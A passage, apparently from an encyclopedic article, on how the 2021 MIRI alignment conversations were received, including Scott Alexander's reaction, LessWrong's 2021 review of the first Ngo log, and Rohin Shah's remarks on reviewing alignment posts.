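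Alexander's own views moved a little towards Christiano's. He became convinced that the comparison between chimpanzees and humans deserves little weight, and complained that Yudkowsky kept using it after arguing that people should rely less on analogies.

### LessWrong's review of the logs

LessWrong holds a yearly review in which users vote and comment on posts that are at least a year old. In the review of posts from 2021, the first Ngo log was among the alignment posts with the most votes.

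One reviewer thought it might be the best of the MIRI conversations and believed that it made many of the important arguments for why alignment is hard, but was unsure what to do with it. Anyone who accepted those arguments would find it much harder to make progress, and much of what people call alignment research would stop seeming real. Many people's jobs and funding depended on the arguments being false, so the reviewer suspected that the field could not act on them even though many of its members found them convincing. The incentive is real, but researchers who considered the arguments weak would also carry on as before, so one cannot tell from the field's behaviour alone which explanation is right.

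Shah complained more generally that many alignment posts were conceptually confused or stated points without arguing for them. A member of the LessWrong team looked through the posts with the most votes and guessed that only two fit this description, one of them the first Ngo log. Shah doubted that more reviews would help, because he expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, and he would have preferred them to check the details. He compared a reader with a good review to the judge in a debate between AIs, who does not have to find every flaw alone.

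Shah had at first claimed that reviewers would need better judgement than the authors. Another participant pointed out that reviewers only needed to make different mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated this, but he still did not expect them to catch much. He already gave many authors detailed feedback in private. He estimated that publishing it would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.
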